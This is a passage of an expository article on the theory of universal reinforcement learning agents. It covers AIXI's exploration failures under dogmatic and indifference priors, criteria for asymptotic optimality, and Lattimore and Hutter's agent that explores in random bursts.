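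Leike gives a short version of Orseau's proof. In an environment μ, the agent can either stay, which gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, or explore, which starts a detour that gives no reward and returns the agent to where it began. A detour that begins at step t lasts H_t(1/t) steps, long enough to use up all but a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight. A detour that begins at step 100 lasts 459 steps with γ = 0.99, and 9,900 steps with the discount weights 1/(t(t+1)). A longer horizon doesn't help the agent, because the detour grows with it.

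Suppose the Bayes-optimal agent explored infinitely often in μ. Each time it starts exploring, at some step t, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, so this value goes to 0 along these steps. The agent's predictions about its own policy converge to the truth, so its estimate of that value must also go to 0.

But the estimate cannot go to 0. The environment μ is deterministic and consistent with everything the agent has seen, so its posterior weight never drops below its prior weight w(μ). Staying forever has value 1/2 in μ, so its value under the mixture is at least w(μ)/2, and the Bayes-optimal policy's value is at least as high. This contradiction shows that the agent explores only finitely often, so from some step t_0 onwards it always stays.

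Not exploring is the right decision in μ. But the class also contains an environment that is identical to μ before step t_0 and in which exploring pays 1 forever from then on. The agent sees and does the same things there as in μ, so it earns 1/2 at every step where 1 was available.

The agent doesn't keep checking, even though its prior gives this second environment some weight too. A smaller class shows why. Let μ have weight 1/2, and let μ_k, the environment in which exploring starts to succeed at step k, have weight 1/(2k(k+1)). If the agent explores at step 9 and gets nothing, it rules out μ_1 to μ_9, and all the later μ_k together have a posterior weight of 1/11. At any later step, exploring succeeds with probability at most 1/11 and otherwise leaves a value of at most 1/10, so it is worth less than 0.2, while staying is worth 0.5. The agent therefore never explores again, even if the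 true environment is μ_10. The probability that exploring will succeed shrinks as the agent rules out environments, but the agent always loses nearly all its remaining value if it explores and fails.

The proof assumes little about the prior beyond a positive weight for μ. Every universal prior gives μ such a weight, so choosing a better universal prior cannot avoid the result. The proof also requires a computable discount function, because the length of the detour depends on that function and μ would otherwise not be a computable environment.

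According to Leike, Orseau named this the "good enough effect", in which the agent eventually finds its current strategy good enough and further exploration not worth the expected loss. Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) calls AIXI suboptimal "in a certain sense" but its behaviour "still the most rational one". *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) likewise says that AIXI may decide, depending on its prior and past observations, that more exploration is not worth the risk.

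Orseau's theorem puts no limit on how late t_0 may be, so an agent with a sensible prior might explore for a very long time and learn almost everything useful before it stops. But under the dogmatic prior, AIXI may never explore at all.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter start from any universal mixture ξ, any computable policy π and a small number ε > 0. They then define one more environment, ν. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. From the first action that differs from π, ν pays 0 forever. Because π is computable, ν belongs to AIXI's environment class, and a universal prior may give it a large weight. Their new mixture is

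ξ' = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

The two weights add up to less than 1, which their definition of a universal prior allows. Only the ratio between them matters.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every history the same probability, so experience never shifts weight from one to the other. After any such history h, the posterior weight of ν is

w(ν | h) = ½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε),

and ξ has the remaining ε/(1+ε). If the agent keeps to π, its value is V_ξ^π(h), since ν and ξ agree about that policy. If it departs, it gets 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so a departure is worth at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. Whenever V_ξ^π(h) is above ε, the action that π prescribes is therefore the only optimal one.

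For ε = 0.1, ν has a weight of 0.909 and departing from π is worth at most 0.091. The agent sticks to π as long as it expects a value above 0.1 from doing so, even if another policy would earn a reward of 1 at every step. As with the slot machine that breaks after a failed try, a longer horizon doesn't make departing more attractive.

The new prior is still universal. Every environment keeps at least a fraction ε/2 of its weight in ξ, which is 5% for ε = 0.1, and the bound on the agent's total prediction error rises by only ln 20, about 3.0 nats. A single departure followed by any non-zero reward would refute ν and leave the agent with ξ. The agent can work this out in advance, but it still expects less reward from departing than from not departing.

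In his thesis, Leike reworked the proof so that the environment class doesn't have to contain the mixture. He paired every environment in the class with a modified copy that behaves identically while the agent follows π but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from π. He assigned 1 − ε of the total weight to these copies and ε to the original mixture, so departing from π has value at most ε.

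Leike and Hutter conclude that a dogmatic prior can trap any Bayesian agent, not just AIXI, if its environments react to its actions and can be reweighted freely. They name a notable exception, the class of all ergodic Markov decision processes with an unbounded effective horizon, which Hutter's self-optimising theorem covers. No environment in that class can give reward 0 forever because of one wrong action, so a prior over the class cannot make the agent expect that penalty for exploring.

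### What a dogmatic AIXI does

In a bandit problem, AIXI can stay forever on any arm with a non-zero expected reward. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 0.2 at every step, the other gives 0.8, and the policy π always pulls the first arm. In the long run the agent correctly expects 0.2 from π, so a threshold of 0.1 is low enough to keep it following π. Early on, it may expect less than 0.1 and might then deviate from π.

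A smaller ε prevents this. The environment is deterministic, so its posterior weight under ξ never falls below w(μ), and the value of π is always at least 0.2 · w(μ). If w(μ) is 2^−20, then ε = 2^−23 keeps AIXI on the poor arm from the first step. In a Markov decision process, AIXI can get stuck in the same way in any loop with non-zero expected reward.

Leike and Hutter give an example from sequence prediction, a task for which universal priors work well. The agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and receives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Let π be a policy that guesses every third bit correctly and all the others wrongly. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π follows this policy and earns 1/3 on average, although random guessing would earn 1/2. It predicts its own rewards well, so it learns to expect two of every three guesses to be wrong. It makes them anyway because it expects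 that departing from π would end all future reward.

AIXI can also imitate any computable policy π so closely that their values at the start differ by less than any chosen ε in every environment. To prove this, Leike and Hutter first choose k so large that the steps after k carry less than ε of the discount weight. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, k = 29 is enough. There are only finitely many histories of length k, and π has a positive value under ξ after each of them, so some positive threshold ε' lies below all these values. A dogmatic prior with threshold ε' makes AIXI follow π exactly for the first k steps, and its later actions change the value by less than ε. If the agent has a finite lifetime, so that rewards after some step m don't count, AIXI can imitate π perfectly, and every policy is the uniquely optimal one under some universal prior.

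In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum discussion of the paper *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a coauthor concluded that one can say little about how much a Bayesian agent will explore without knowing its prior, because almost all policies are Bayes-optimal for some universal prior.

The same result affects the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, which scores a policy by its value at the start under a universal mixture. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own mixture. If the two mixtures differ, AIXI can imitate a policy whose score is close to the minimum. There is also a universal mixture under which the policy "do nothing" scores within ε of the maximum.

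### Two ways out

The agent departs from π when the reward it expects from π falls low enough. If ε is 0.1 and the poor arm stops giving any reward, the agent's expectation for π eventually falls toward 0. It then loses almost no expected reward by departing, so the small weight on ξ can determine whether it does.

A very short horizon can have the same effect. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if its horizon is one step, because such an agent is too hedonistic for any threat of hell to deter it. For example, when the next two guesses of the every-third-bit policy are both wrong, its value is about 0.30 for γ = 0.9, well above a threshold of 0.1, but only 0.009 for γ = 0.1. With a horizon of one step, the policy is worth 0 at every wrong guess, so the agent loses nothing by guessing the other bit. If it then receives a reward, it has refuted ν.

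This doesn't get the agent to leave π in every task. On the bandit arm that pays 0.2, even an agent that looks only one step ahead values π at 0.2. Since ν pays 0 on the same step when the agent leaves π, the agent stays on that arm.

### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's other bad prior makes all policies equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The construction changes the universal machine to treat the first m bits of every program as a mask. At each step, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one if the corresponding mask bit is 1, or leaves it unchanged if the bit is 0, and then passes the result to the rest of the program.

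With m = 10 there are 1,024 masks, all with the same weight. Whatever ten actions the agent takes, the masks turn them into each of the 1,024 possible action sequences exactly once. Under the mixture, the probability of any series of observations and rewards therefore doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so its choices depend only on how it breaks ties. Experience doesn't help, because finding out that action 1 earned a reward at the first step would reveal something about the first bit of the mask, but the bit for the second step is independent of it. With more than two actions, the mask shifts the actions around a cycle instead of swapping them.

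This prior is easier to dismiss than the dogmatic one. The altered machine is designed for a particular m and has no program of m bits or fewer, so the result no longer holds if one extends the agent's lifetime without changing the machine. Leike and Hutter point to a similar weakness in pure prediction. If the shortest program for the sequence is longer than m bits, the error bound allows an error at each of the first m steps.

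### The search for a natural machine

One objection is that nobody would choose such priors. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and think their results can guide the search for a natural one. It is hard to find a criterion that excludes the bad machines without just listing them.

For prediction, theorists have been able to leave open which universal machine to use. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in algorithmic information theory, which studies the lengths of programs, usually prove results that hold for every universal machine and treat the choice between machines as largely insignificant. They can do this because the probabilities that any two universal machines assign to a string differ by at most a constant factor.

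The dogmatic mixture meets this condition. It is at least ε/2 times ξ, and because ξ already gives ν some weight w(ν), it is at most (1/(2w(ν)) + ε/2) times ξ. A passive predictor can recover from such a factor because new data keep distinguishing the candidates. AIXI doesn't recover, because it would have to depart from π to get the data that distinguish ν from ξ.

A stricter criterion, which goes back to Hutter's 2005 book, uses compilers, programs that make one machine behave like another. One could require that a natural machine have a short compiler on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter also consider the reverse, that the reference machine have a short compiler on the natural one. This should limit how far a machine can favour complicated and unusual environments by giving them very short programs.

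The reverse requirement rules out the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since the compiler for the reference machine can take m bits, which is a million bits for a lifetime of a million steps. It constrains the dogmatic prior much less, because that compiler needs only about log2(1/ε) bits, which is 4 bits for ε = 0.1 and 23 bits for the bandit example, where ε = 2^−23. The compiler in the other direction must describe the reference machine, π and ε, and these descriptions are short if π is as simple as "always pull the first arm". A limit loose enough to allow a range of ordinary machines would probably also allow the dogmatic prior's machine.

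As Leike and Hutter point out, the criterion also just shifts the choice of machine to the choice of a reference machine. If the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.1 were the reference, the ordinary machine would be just 4 bits away, and the compiler lengths would give no reason to call the dogmatic one strange.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to eliminate the need to choose a reference machine. According to Leike and Hutter, he let the probability that one universal machine simulates another depend on the length of the compiler, and looked for a stationary distribution. This is like a random walk from machine to machine in which shorter compilers make a step more likely. If the share of time spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, those shares could be used to rank the machines. Müller found that no stationary distribution exists. Another definition might still work, but Leike and Hutter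 saw no answer in sight.

Another example in Leike's thesis shows that two machines that compute exactly the same thing can still affect an agent differently. The agent is AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, which has limits on computing time and program length. AIXItl searches for programs that come with a proof that they never overestimate their own value, and at each step it follows the one with the highest estimate.

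Leike alters the universal machine so that before it runs any program, it spends some time searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. If it found one, it would output an impossible value of 2. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the altered machine behaves exactly like the original. But by Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a version of AIXItl that relies on proofs in Peano arithmetic cannot verify any program and has no program to follow.

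People have also asked whether training could repair a bad prior. If an outsider forced the agent to depart from π once and a reward followed, that would refute ν. A slightly different ν avoids this by giving reward 0 only for departures after step one million, so a shorter training phase provides no evidence against it. In the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant objects that the agent apparently cannot update away from its belief during the training phase. The discussion also includes a concession that there is a "fuzzy domain" of good universal priors, because training would take ridiculously long from a ridiculous starting point, and a request to define this more specific class. Leike and Hutter's results also suggest that such a definition is needed, since universality alone evidently doesn't exclude the bad priors.

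Recent accounts of AIXI's exploration still differ. *From AGI to ASI* gives a favourable one, in which AIXI solves the trade-off between exploration and exploitation "automatically, or rather, implicitly". It explores only where it expects the information to be useful, unlike agents that receive a bonus for anything novel, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment. This accurately describes what a Bayes-optimal agent does by its own standard, but the agent's certainty need not come from evidence. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, AIXI is 91% certain of ν before its first action and exactly as certain after a million steps.

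Meulemans and colleagues accept that a badly chosen universal prior can keep AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour, and point to added exploration, such as Thompson sampling, as a way to alleviate the problem. They attribute the failure to the choice of prior, which fits Leike and Hutter's result better than Orseau's. A good prior, if someone could identify one, could keep AIXI from imitating a foolish policy, but it could not make AIXI asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because Orseau's proof applies to every universal prior. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in all of them has to explore at times even when exploring lowers its expected reward under its own prior.

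## Which kinds of asymptotic optimality are possible

Orseau's theorem covers only Bayes-optimal agents. Lattimore and Hutter then asked what any agent can achieve if its environment may be any computable one. The answer depends on the kind of convergence required, how fast the agent's horizon grows, and whether the agent may choose its actions at random.

### Four kinds of convergence

Write gap_t for the gap V_μ*(h_t) − V_μ^π(h_t). Leike distinguishes four ways in which it can go to 0:

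- strong: gap_t → 0 with probability 1
- weak: the running average (gap_1 + … + gap_t)/t → 0 with probability 1
- in mean: the expected value E[gap_t] → 0
- in probability: for every ε > 0, the probability that gap_t exceeds ε goes to 0

As before, the statement has to be true for every environment in the class.

Convergence in mean and convergence in probability are equivalent here, because the gap never exceeds 1. If the expected gap is 0.0001, the gap exceeds 0.01 with a probability of at most 1%. Conversely, if the gap exceeds 0.01 with a probability of 1%, its expected value is at most 0.02. Leike compares convergence in probability to the "probably approximately correct" guarantees of learning theory, but unlike them, it doesn't bound how long learning takes.

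Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean. If the gaps go to 0, their running average does too. Their expected value also goes to 0, because the gaps are bounded. Neither of the two weaker criteria implies the other.

Leike gives a bandit example of a policy that is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean. One arm always gives reward 1 and the other always gives 0. The policy pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good arm at all other steps. With geometric discounting, the gap is at least 1 − γ whenever the policy pulls the bad arm, because 1 − γ is the current step's share of the remaining weight. For γ = 0.9, the gap is at least 0.1 at every such step, so it does not go to 0. The example is deterministic, so the expected gap does not go to 0 either.

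The running average does go to 0. A bad pull causes a gap of 0.1 at its own step, 0.09 at the step before, 0.081 at the step before that, and so on, for a total of less than 1. The first million steps contain only 20 bad pulls, so the average gap over those steps is below 0.00002.

The result also depends on discounting. With weights 1/(t(t+1)), a single bad pull matters less and less as the horizon grows, and the same policy is strongly optimal in this bandit.

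A different schedule, with the same bandit and geometric discounting, gives a policy that is optimal in mean but not weakly optimal. At each step 2^k, the agent randomly picks one arm to pull until step 2^(k+1), choosing the bad arm with probability 1/k and the good arm otherwise. The expected gap is at most 1/k, which goes to 0. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite and the decisions are independent, so with probability 1 the agent chooses the bad arm infinitely often. Each stretch on the bad arm is as long as all the steps before it, so at its end the running average of the gap is close to one half.

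Leike considers weak asymptotic optimality and asymptotic optimality in mean fairly similar, because both allow infinitely many serious mistakes. Weak optimality requires the fraction of time taken up by mistakes to vanish, while optimality in mean requires their probability to vanish. Lattimore and Hutter concede that averaging over time is somewhat arbitrary, since one could also limit the number of serious errors much more tightly. They chose the weakest criterion of this form that still made sense to them, and found that even this was too strong for some discount functions.

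AIXI meets none of the four criteria, because its gap in Orseau's counterexample eventually stays at 1/2.

Hutter's older notion of a self-optimising policy is stricter than strong optimality because it requires the gap to go to 0 on every history, including histories the policy would never produce. No policy has this property in all computable environments, even if we average the gaps. Lattimore and Hutter point out that if any policy had it, AIXI would too, which Orseau's theorem rules out.

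### Deterministic policies

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments. Their proof uses two environments, here called "plain" and "vault", that the policy never distinguishes. The agent has two actions, up and down. In the plain environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0.

A long run from step t is a run of down that starts at t and lasts until it has used up at least a quarter of the weight that remained at t. This takes H_t(3/4) steps, which is 3 steps for γ = 0.9 and 29 steps for γ = 0.99. When the policy starts a long run in the plain environment, its value is at most 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, so the gap is at least 1/8. A strongly optimal policy can therefore complete only finitely many long runs in that environment. Let T be a step after which it never completes another.

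The vault environment is identical to the plain one before step T. From step T on, up still gives a reward of 1/2, and down still gives 0 until the agent completes a long run that it began at step T or later. The step that completes the run gives a reward of 1, and so does every later down.

The policy never completes such a run, so its history is the same in both environments and its value in the vault is at most 1/2. If it switched to down permanently at any step from T onwards, it would earn 0 on steps with at most a quarter of the remaining weight and 1 on the rest. Switching would therefore be worth at least 3/4, so the gap is at least 1/4. For γ = 0.9, the agent would give up its reward on only two steps, and switching would be worth 0.81.

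The policy has this gap at every step from T onwards, so it is not even weakly optimal in the vault. A deterministic policy must therefore either keep completing long runs forever, with a gap of at least 1/8 each time in the plain environment, or stop and permanently miss a quarter of the value in some vault. Weak optimality permits the first option if the runs are rare enough, but optimality in mean does not, because the gap equals its expected value when both the policy and the environment are deterministic. Leike describes exploring infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon, as intuitively necessary for any kind of asymptotic optimality.

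The vault is computable even if the policy is not, because T is a single number and some program contains it. The discount function does have to be computable, as in Orseau's proof. Lattimore and Hutter think strongly optimal policies probably exist for some incomputable discount functions, but they expect those functions to be pathological.

### What randomness changes

Lattimore and Hutter's abstract says that "no agent" can satisfy the strong version, but they define a policy as a function from histories to single actions. They take the main lesson to be that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring. Leike later stressed that their theorem covers only deterministic policies, and in 2016 Leike and colleagues still listed as open the question of whether a randomising policy could be strongly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) answered it in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal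 Agent in General Environments* by constructing an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, provided its horizon is bounded.

The earlier proof fails for a randomising policy because the step T need not exist. The value of such a policy is an average over its own future random choices, so a small chance of a bad action reduces it only a little. In the bandit with one arm that gives reward 1 and one that gives reward 0, suppose the agent pulls the bad arm at step t with probability 1/t. Its gap after any history is at most 1/t, so it is strongly optimal in this bandit. Yet with probability 1 it never stops pulling the bad arm, and the probability that it makes no bad pull between step 1,000 and step one million is only about 0.1%. The policy with bad pulls at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes them about as rarely, but each is certain in advance,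 so its value just before a bad pull is reduced by the full loss from that pull.

To open the vault, an agent has to explore for several steps in a row. If it plays down with probability 1/t at each step, it plays down three times in a row with probability about 1/t³. These probabilities have a finite sum, so it completes such a run only finitely often. If it instead plays down with probability 1/ln t, it completes runs of every fixed length infinitely often, and the probability of exploring still goes to 0.

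If an agent committed itself to a whole exploratory expedition after the first step, its value would fall every time it began one. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by having their agent decide at every step whether to continue. Thompson sampling instead spends a whole effective horizon following the optimal policy for the environment it has sampled, and Leike and colleagues show that this prevents it from being strongly asymptotically optimal.

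A fixed schedule can also fail when an environment rewards exploration only at rare moments. Suppose that down becomes the better action only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will explore at only 2 of those steps on average over its whole lifetime, so it may well never find out. The agent of Cohen and colleagues instead explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

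Kim and Lee prove that their agent AIQI satisfies the ε-version of strong optimality, which allows a gap of up to ε, if its predictor has a grain of truth for every environment in the class. They also show that a policy with this property in every environment of a class has it in the Bayesian mixture of the class, and so comes close to Bayes optimality in the long run.

The relaxation does not help deterministic policies much. The gaps in the proof are at least 1/8 in the plain environment and 1/4 in the vault, so no deterministic policy achieves an ε below 1/8 in all computable environments. The relaxation does make the problem easier for a randomising agent, which can now explore at a small constant rate for ever. If γ = 0.9 and the agent explores with probability 0.001 at each step, its value falls by less than 0.01, even if a single exploratory action forfeits all later reward.

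### Computable policies

Lattimore and Hutter's second result is that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. Given such a policy π, they define an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the one π prescribes, and 0 otherwise. This environment is computable because π is. The policy π always gets 0 in it, while an agent that knew the environment would get 1 at every step, so the gap is always 1, whatever the discount function.

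A computable policy with access to random numbers does better against such an environment, but it is still not asymptotically optimal. Suppose there are two actions, and the environment gives a reward of 1 for the action the policy is less likely to choose and 0 for the other. Even if the environment can compute the policy's probabilities only to within 0.01, the policy earns the reward with probability at most 0.51, so its expected reward is at least 0.49 below the optimum at every step.

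Cohen and colleagues mention that a simple modification of the 2011 proof shows that no computable stochastic policy is strongly optimal. The environment just described gives one such modification, and because the gap never shrinks, it also rules out weak optimality and optimality in mean. Lattimore and Hutter had left open whether a computable stochastic policy could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely.

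The result is less damaging than it sounds because, as Lattimore and Hutter point out, the hostile environment is a single one, about as complex as the policy itself, and the world does not generally seem adversarial. They see a possible exception when the environment is itself a learning agent, since the two agents could then compete by becoming ever more complex.

Smaller classes of environments are also easier. Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent for deterministic environments can run on an ordinary computer with a source of random numbers if a program can list the computable environments in its class. No program can list all computable environments and nothing else, but a program can list, for example, the finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

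Leike constructs a limit computable agent that is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. Limit computable means that a program can calculate each of the agent's actions by outputting a guess and revising it finitely many times, though it never indicates which revision is the last.

Weak optimality in all deterministic computable environments requires an incomputable policy, but it does not require true randomness. Lattimore and Hutter's agent explores in random bursts, and they note that one can replace its random numbers with a fixed sequence that passes every computable test for randomness. The policy is then deterministic and still weakly optimal. No program can compute the sequence, so the hostile environment cannot predict the agent's actions.

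### Horizons that grow with time

The remaining impossibility proof shows that a long horizon can rule out even weak optimality. Lattimore and Hutter use the weights 1/(t(t+1)), which put half of the weight remaining at step t on the steps from t to 2t − 1. They again compare a plain environment with a vault. In the plain one, up gives a reward of 1/2, and down now gives 1/4 instead of 0, so exploring loses less reward than before.

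Suppose a deterministic policy plays down from some step t through step 2t. Its gap is at least 1/16 during the first half of these steps, which makes up a quarter of all steps up to 2t, so the gap's running average at step 2t is at least 1/64. If this happened infinitely often, the running average would not go to 0. A weakly optimal policy therefore does this only finitely often, so there is again a last time.

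The vault differs from the plain environment only after that time. If the agent plays down from some step t through step 2t, down gives reward 1 from then on. The policy never does this, so its value is at most 1/2. Playing down forever would give reward 1/4 on half of the remaining weight and 1 on the other half, for a value of 5/8. The policy's value is therefore at least 1/8 below optimal at every later step, so the running average of this gap cannot go to 0.

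With geometric discounting, the agent can avoid this outcome because a sufficient test always takes the same number of steps. For γ = 0.99, a run of 29 steps covers a quarter of the remaining discount weight, whenever it starts. If the agent makes one such run after each power of two, it spends about 600 of its first million steps on them, and the fraction keeps falling. Under the weights 1/(t(t+1)), a test that starts at step one million ends at step two million, so it takes up half of the agent's steps up to that point.

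For deterministic policies, weak optimality in all computable environments becomes impossible once horizons grow in proportion to time. Lattimore and Hutter expected their proof to extend to other discount functions with such horizons. According to Leike, Lattimore later proved that a deterministic policy can be weakly optimal in all computable environments only if H_t(ε)/t goes to 0 for every ε. This condition fails for all weights of the form t^−β with β > 1.

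If the horizon grows more slowly than time and never shrinks, weak optimality is possible in any countable class of stochastic environments. Lattimore's BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added exploration phases, achieves it. The discount weights e^(−√t)/√t, which Leike and colleagues use for another purpose, give such a horizon. With ε = 0.05, the horizon is about 600 steps at step 10,000 (6% of the agent's age) and about 6,000 steps at step one million (0.6%).

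One way to avoid this dependence on the discount function is to admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so that the agent can maximise their sum. Lattimore and Hutter consider this alternative, under which all their impossibility results still hold but their possibility result does not.

### Open questions

The most important open question is whether a randomising agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that it cannot. Their proof for bounded horizons relies on the agent's predictions about the next k steps eventually becoming accurate for every fixed k. This does not guarantee accuracy when k grows with time. For example, if the prediction error for the next k steps at time t were k/t, it would go to 0 for every fixed k but would always be 1 for k = t.

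The vault example leaves the question open, even if the horizon grows in proportion to time. Suppose an agent starts a run of "down" actions at every step 2^k and abandons the run at each later step s with probability log2(k)/s. The run lasts until step 2^(k+1) with probability about 1/k. The sum of these probabilities is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent completes infinitely many runs and eventually opens the vault.

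At any step of a run, however, that run takes up, in expectation, only about 1/(1 + log2 k) of the agent's remaining weight, and later runs add an amount of the same order. Both go to 0, so the agent is also strongly optimal in the plain environment. The decline is extremely slow, and at step one million the current run still accounts for about 19% of the weight. The example does not show that any agent succeeds in all computable environments, but an impossibility proof would need a different construction. Kim and Lee's 2026 result is about the ε-version, so it leaves the original question open.

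It is also unclear whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Leike and colleagues proved that it is optimal in mean, without any condition on the horizon, and said that the weak version remained open. Cohen and colleagues describe it as weakly optimal and cite that paper, but the paper does not prove weak optimality.

The table lists the main results. "All computable" includes stochastic environments unless otherwise noted, and the last column applies to the class in the same row.

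| Criterion | Class of environments | Horizon | Possible? | Agent | Computable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, deterministic policy | All deterministic computable | Any, if the discount function is computable | No | None | – |
| Strong, randomising policy | All computable | Bounded | Yes | Inq, by Cohen and colleagues | No |
| Strong, randomising policy | All computable | Unbounded | Open | None known | No, if one exists |
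| In mean, randomising policy | All computable | No condition | Yes | Thompson sampling, by Leike and colleagues | No |
| Weak | All deterministic computable | Constant (geometric discounting) | Yes | Random bursts of exploration, by Lattimore and Hutter | No |
| Weak | Deterministic computable environments that a program can list | Constant (geometric discounting) | Yes | The same agent | Yes, with random numbers |
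| Weak | All computable | Grows more slowly than time | Yes | BayesExp, by Lattimore | No |
| Weak, deterministic policy | All deterministic computable | Grows in proportion to time | No | None | – |

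## Following the simplest consistent model and exploring at random

Alongside their impossibility results, Lattimore and Hutter constructed the first agent known to be weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, provided it discounts geometrically. The agent follows a single model of its environment, rather than a Bayesian average over many, and occasionally acts at random.

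### The agent

The agent has a list μ_1, μ_2, μ_3, and so on, of the deterministic environments in the class. An environment is consistent with a history if, given the agent's actions, it would have produced exactly the observations and rewards in that history. Most of the time, the agent takes the action that would be optimal in the first consistent environment on the list. But at each step t, it starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/t. A burst lasts about log t steps. If there are two actions, the agent chooses between them during a burst by tossing a fair coin.

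Over its first million steps, the agent starts about 14 bursts on average and spends only about 100 steps exploring.

### Why it works

The agent changes its model only finitely often. Once an environment is inconsistent with the history, it stays inconsistent, so the agent only moves down the list. It cannot move past the true environment μ, which is always consistent. If μ is number 1,000 on the list, the agent changes models at most 999 times. Eventually it keeps one model ν, which fits everything it will ever see but may not be μ.

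The next step is to show that ν is good enough. Suppose the optimal policy for ν falls short in μ so often that the average gap does not go to 0. Then ν must be wrong about one of two policies. If it overrates its own optimal policy, the agent refutes ν by following that policy, as it does most of the time. If it underrates the policy that is really optimal, then following the latter for an effective horizon would produce an observation or reward that ν rules out. Otherwise both environments would give that policy nearly the same value. (Lattimore and Hutter's lemma covers only the second case explicitly.)

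In the second case, a burst can refute ν by luck. If the horizon is h steps, the coin tosses match the optimal actions for all h steps with probability 2^−h. Bursts keep getting longer while the horizon under geometric discounting stays fixed, so every late burst is long enough to have this chance. Infinitely many bursts start at steps where the gap is large. For example, if the gap is large at every tenth step, the burst probabilities at those steps add up to roughly a tenth of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. Some burst therefore refutes ν with probability 1, which contradicts the assumption that the agent keeps it.

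Weak optimality also requires the average loss from the bursts themselves to go to 0. A burst noticeably lowers the agent's value only while it is in progress or will start within the next h steps. Lattimore and Hutter show that the expected number of such steps among the first 2^i is less than i(i+1)h. For h = 29, this bound is 1.2% of the first million or so steps and 0.0025% of the first billion or so. The average loss from exploring therefore goes to 0, and the agent is weakly optimal. It is not strongly optimal, because its value drops to that of random actions each time it begins a long burst.

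The proof does not rule out extremely slow learning. For γ = 0.9, a horizon of 29 steps contains all but 5% of the discount weight. If refuting ν takes 29 particular actions in a row, a long enough burst has a one in 537 million chance of succeeding, and bursts only reach that length after step one trillion. The agent makes about ln T bursts on average before step T, so it would not reach an average of 537 million bursts until a step whose number has more than 233 million digits.

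Short tests are much easier. For γ = 0.9, the vault in the earlier impossibility proof opens after three "down" actions in a row. If it can be opened from the start, every burst from step 8 onwards has at least a one in eight chance of opening it. On average, the agent has started eight such bursts by about step 24,000. Lattimore and Hutter concede that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour than behaviour in the limit.

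They also expect the theorem to extend to horizons that grow no faster than log t, if the agent makes its bursts longer and adjusts how often it starts them.

### Ordering the list by description length

The theorem holds for any order of the list. If shorter programs come first, the agent follows the simplest environment that fits its experience. A true environment whose shortest program has 20 bits then comes after at most about two million others. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demo of universal agents, describes a minimum description length (MDL) agent that also follows the simplest environment that fits its experience, but without random bursts.

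The MDL agent gives no weight to any environment except the simplest consistent one, even if another environment's program is only slightly longer. In the slot machine example, the known arm pays 0.5 and the unknown arm pays either 1 forever or 0 forever. The MDL agent tries the unknown arm at once if the environment in which it pays 1 has the shorter program, but never tries it if that program is one bit longer than the other. In the second case, a Bayes-optimal agent with the corresponding prior would assign a probability of one third to the arm paying 1, well above the 9.1% threshold for γ = 0.9, and would try it.

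Lattimore and Hutter think that their agent, with its list of environments ordered by complexity, would probably behave much like AIXI, except that it would keep exploring. They also conjecture that AIXI would become weakly optimal if similar bursts of exploration were added. Aslanides and colleagues found that the MDL agent clearly outperformed a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior in simple deterministic gridworlds, because the MDL agent's list began with environments in which the source of reward was near the starting point.

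Noise causes a more serious problem, because a noisy environment may give every possible history a positive probability. Suppose an arm wins 80% of the time, but the first environment on the list gives it a 50% chance of winning. After 800 wins in 1,000 pulls, the results are more than 10^83 times as probable under the true environment as under the first one, but they are still possible under the first one, so the agent never discards it. *AIXIjs* gives the example of a slightly noisy video feed, where no single image can strictly falsify an environment.

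One remedy is to discard an environment when the history becomes too improbable under it compared with another environment, but an unlucky history can then lead the agent to discard the true one. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) uses such a threshold for agents that follow the most rewarding model not yet discarded, and its guarantee for stochastic environments holds only with high probability.

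In *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, Daniil Ryabko and Hutter had earlier used a more deliberate form of exploration for stochastic environments. Their agent follows the policy suited to a second candidate environment for longer and longer stretches. If it kept doing this forever with the same two candidates, it would gather enough evidence to rule out at least one of them. Lattimore and Hutter believed that their own agent could be extended to noisy environments in a similar way, though they expected the analysis to be messy.

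### How fast random exploration can fade

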